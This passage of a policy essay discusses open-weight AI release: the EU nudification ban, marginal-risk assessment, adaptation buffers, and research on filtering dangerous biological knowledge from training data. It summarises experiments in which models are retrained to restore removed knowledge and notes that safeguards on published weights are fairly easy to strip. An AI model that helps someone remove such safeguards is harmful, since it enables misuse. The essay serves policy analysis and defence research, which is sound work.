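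It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that this law applies to platforms and search engines and may not cover the nudify sites themselves, so the two laws complement each other. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that the laws still leave a gap, because the strictest duties fall on the largest platforms and most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found live fake images of eight, all women. They want app stores, payment companies, hosting companies and domain registrars to be legally required to check whom they serve, and they want the ban to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models.

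Those duties could work against the websites. They would leave alone the person who downloads Qwen and runs it at home.

### How much a release adds

The debate over open weights began well before the nudify ban, and much of it concerns what to compare a new model with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method, which one can try out on a hypothetical new face model published today:

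1. **Specify the threat.** A stalker identifies a woman from a photo taken in the street.
2. **Assess the risk that exists without the new model.** It is high, because the stalker can pay PimEyes.
3. **Assess existing defences.** They are weak, since opt-outs don't last.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** There is hardly any, because equally good models are already available.
5. **Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.** There is almost nothing new to defend against.
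6. **State uncertainties and assumptions.** The new model might, for example, be much better at recognising teenagers.

The method would rightly clear this model for release, because keeping it secret would protect nobody. In 2015 the same steps would have led to a more worrying result, since the public had no comparable service.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models. They also found that people who disagreed had often studied different steps of the problem. This is a fair criticism of alarming claims, but it doesn't show that open-weight models add no risk.

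Marginal risk has another weakness when releases follow one another quickly. If each new model makes some harmful task 10% easier than the model before, every release looks minor, but after ten of them the task is 2.6 times as easy, and nobody has approved the total change. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point would avoid this, but the tenth developer would then be held responsible for what the first nine did.

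The benefits also matter. Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, audit it independently and avoid dependence on a few suppliers. Face models have had similar uses, such as sorting family photos.

### Adapting, and the time available for it

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues assume in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that capabilities will spread. Controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and it also blocks useful applications. They recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion by helping people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

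One way to see how the three fit together is to write the expected harm as

n × p × d

where n is the number of harmful attempts, p the chance that one succeeds and d the damage if it does. Measures to avoid harmful use reduce n, defences reduce p, and remedies reduce d. Halving all three would cut the expected harm to an eighth, although no single measure did better than half.

Most of the measures used against face search are adaptive in this sense. Removing an app from app stores reduces attempts, blocking searches for children's faces makes some attempts fail, and the Facebook settlement was a remedy. For biological misuse, the equivalents would be checks by suppliers, better detection of outbreaks, and stocks of vaccines and protective equipment. A remedy can repay part of a financial loss but does little for people who have died, so limiting the harm from biological misuse depends almost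 entirely on prevention and defence.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that societies should make use of what she calls adaptation buffers. A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models, then becomes cheaper to reproduce, and the buffer is the time before many people can reproduce it. Toner thinks that trying to stop the spread altogether would need increasingly intrusive controls, and that governments should use the buffer to strengthen their defences.

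Governments had a long time to prepare before face search spread, and they largely wasted it. Eric Schmidt described the danger six years before PimEyes opened. Illinois already had its biometric law, but the EU's ban on scraping faces took effect only in 2025.

The buffer for general-purpose models seems to be much shorter. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. On some tests there was hardly any gap. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Leading Chinese open models did about as well, and the best open and closed models came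 within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

Scoring well on such a test is far from carrying out an attack. These figures are also more than a year old, and the lag may have grown or shrunk since. When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability.

Even so, three months is very short for a legislature. The EU's nudify ban was fast by EU standards, but it applied eleven months after users flooded the internet with fake nudes made by Grok at the start of 2026. If open models follow closed ones within three months, a government that waits for a closed model to cause harm will usually be too late. Defences that don't depend on a particular model, such as checks on suppliers or faster software repairs, can begin before anybody knows which model will make them necessary.

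Developers could lengthen the buffer by releasing a model in stages. They could give access first to selected researchers, then to paying customers through the developers' own servers, and publish the weights only if they found nothing alarming. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends widening access gradually and monitoring how people use the model at each stage. Monitoring becomes much harder once the weights are public.

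### Taking knowledge out before release

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of the weights. They removed related text from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To test whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, they trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed, or roughly 2,000 books. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks.

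Filtering makes a frontier model a little more like a face model, because the user again needs something from outside the model. Its main weakness in the same experiments was that the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it with the question. An agent that can search the web might find some of that information itself. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is scattered or hard to obtain.

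Filtering also suits some harms better than others. Removing a narrow area of biology doesn't affect most users, but the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the same as the knowledge needed to write and repair it. The models in the experiment were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might infer more of the missing facts. Developers can't filter a model they have already published, so older unfiltered models stay available, much as older uncloaked photos do.

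Several proposals from 2026 deal with what happens after a model is released. One is to trace altered copies, either by working out which original model a copy descends from or by hiding a mark in the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that a determined person can defeat both methods with some effort. Tracing would help enforce the EU's rule on people who modify models, but it identifies the original model, not the person who altered it.

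Developers can also set conditions in the licence. Some publish acceptable use policies that forbid harmful uses, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains. Experience with face models gives little reason for confidence in such conditions. Microsoft restricted one of its photo collections to non-commercial use, but most of the repositories offering models trained on it dropped the restriction. A licence gives a developer grounds to sue a company it can identify, but it won't deter an anonymous criminal.

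Disclosure laws leave out many models. The EU mainly requires developers to report on safety risks when training used more than 10^25 calculations, and California when it used more than 10^26. Training a face model or an image model that makes fake nudes takes far fewer.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* recommends keeping the most capable class of models closed and allowing open release below it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar case for tiers and would require developers to pass specific safety tests before publishing weights. A tiered rule fits the difference between frequent and catastrophic harm fairly well. Developers could release models whose worst likely use is a harm like fake nudes, with safeguards and pressure on the chokepoints afterwards. A model that might substantially help someone start an epidemic would stay closed until defences improved.

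A single developer that publishes an open-weight model undoes the caution of the others, which is also how Google's restraint over face search failed. The problem is worse for open-weight models because several of the strongest come from China, so an American or European rule on release would not bind their developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share, because the weights cross borders and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove. Its research priorities include testing models against deliberate retraining before release, making them reliably unlearn dangerous abilities, and strengthening society's defences against misuse. A government can strengthen its own society's defences without any other country's agreement.
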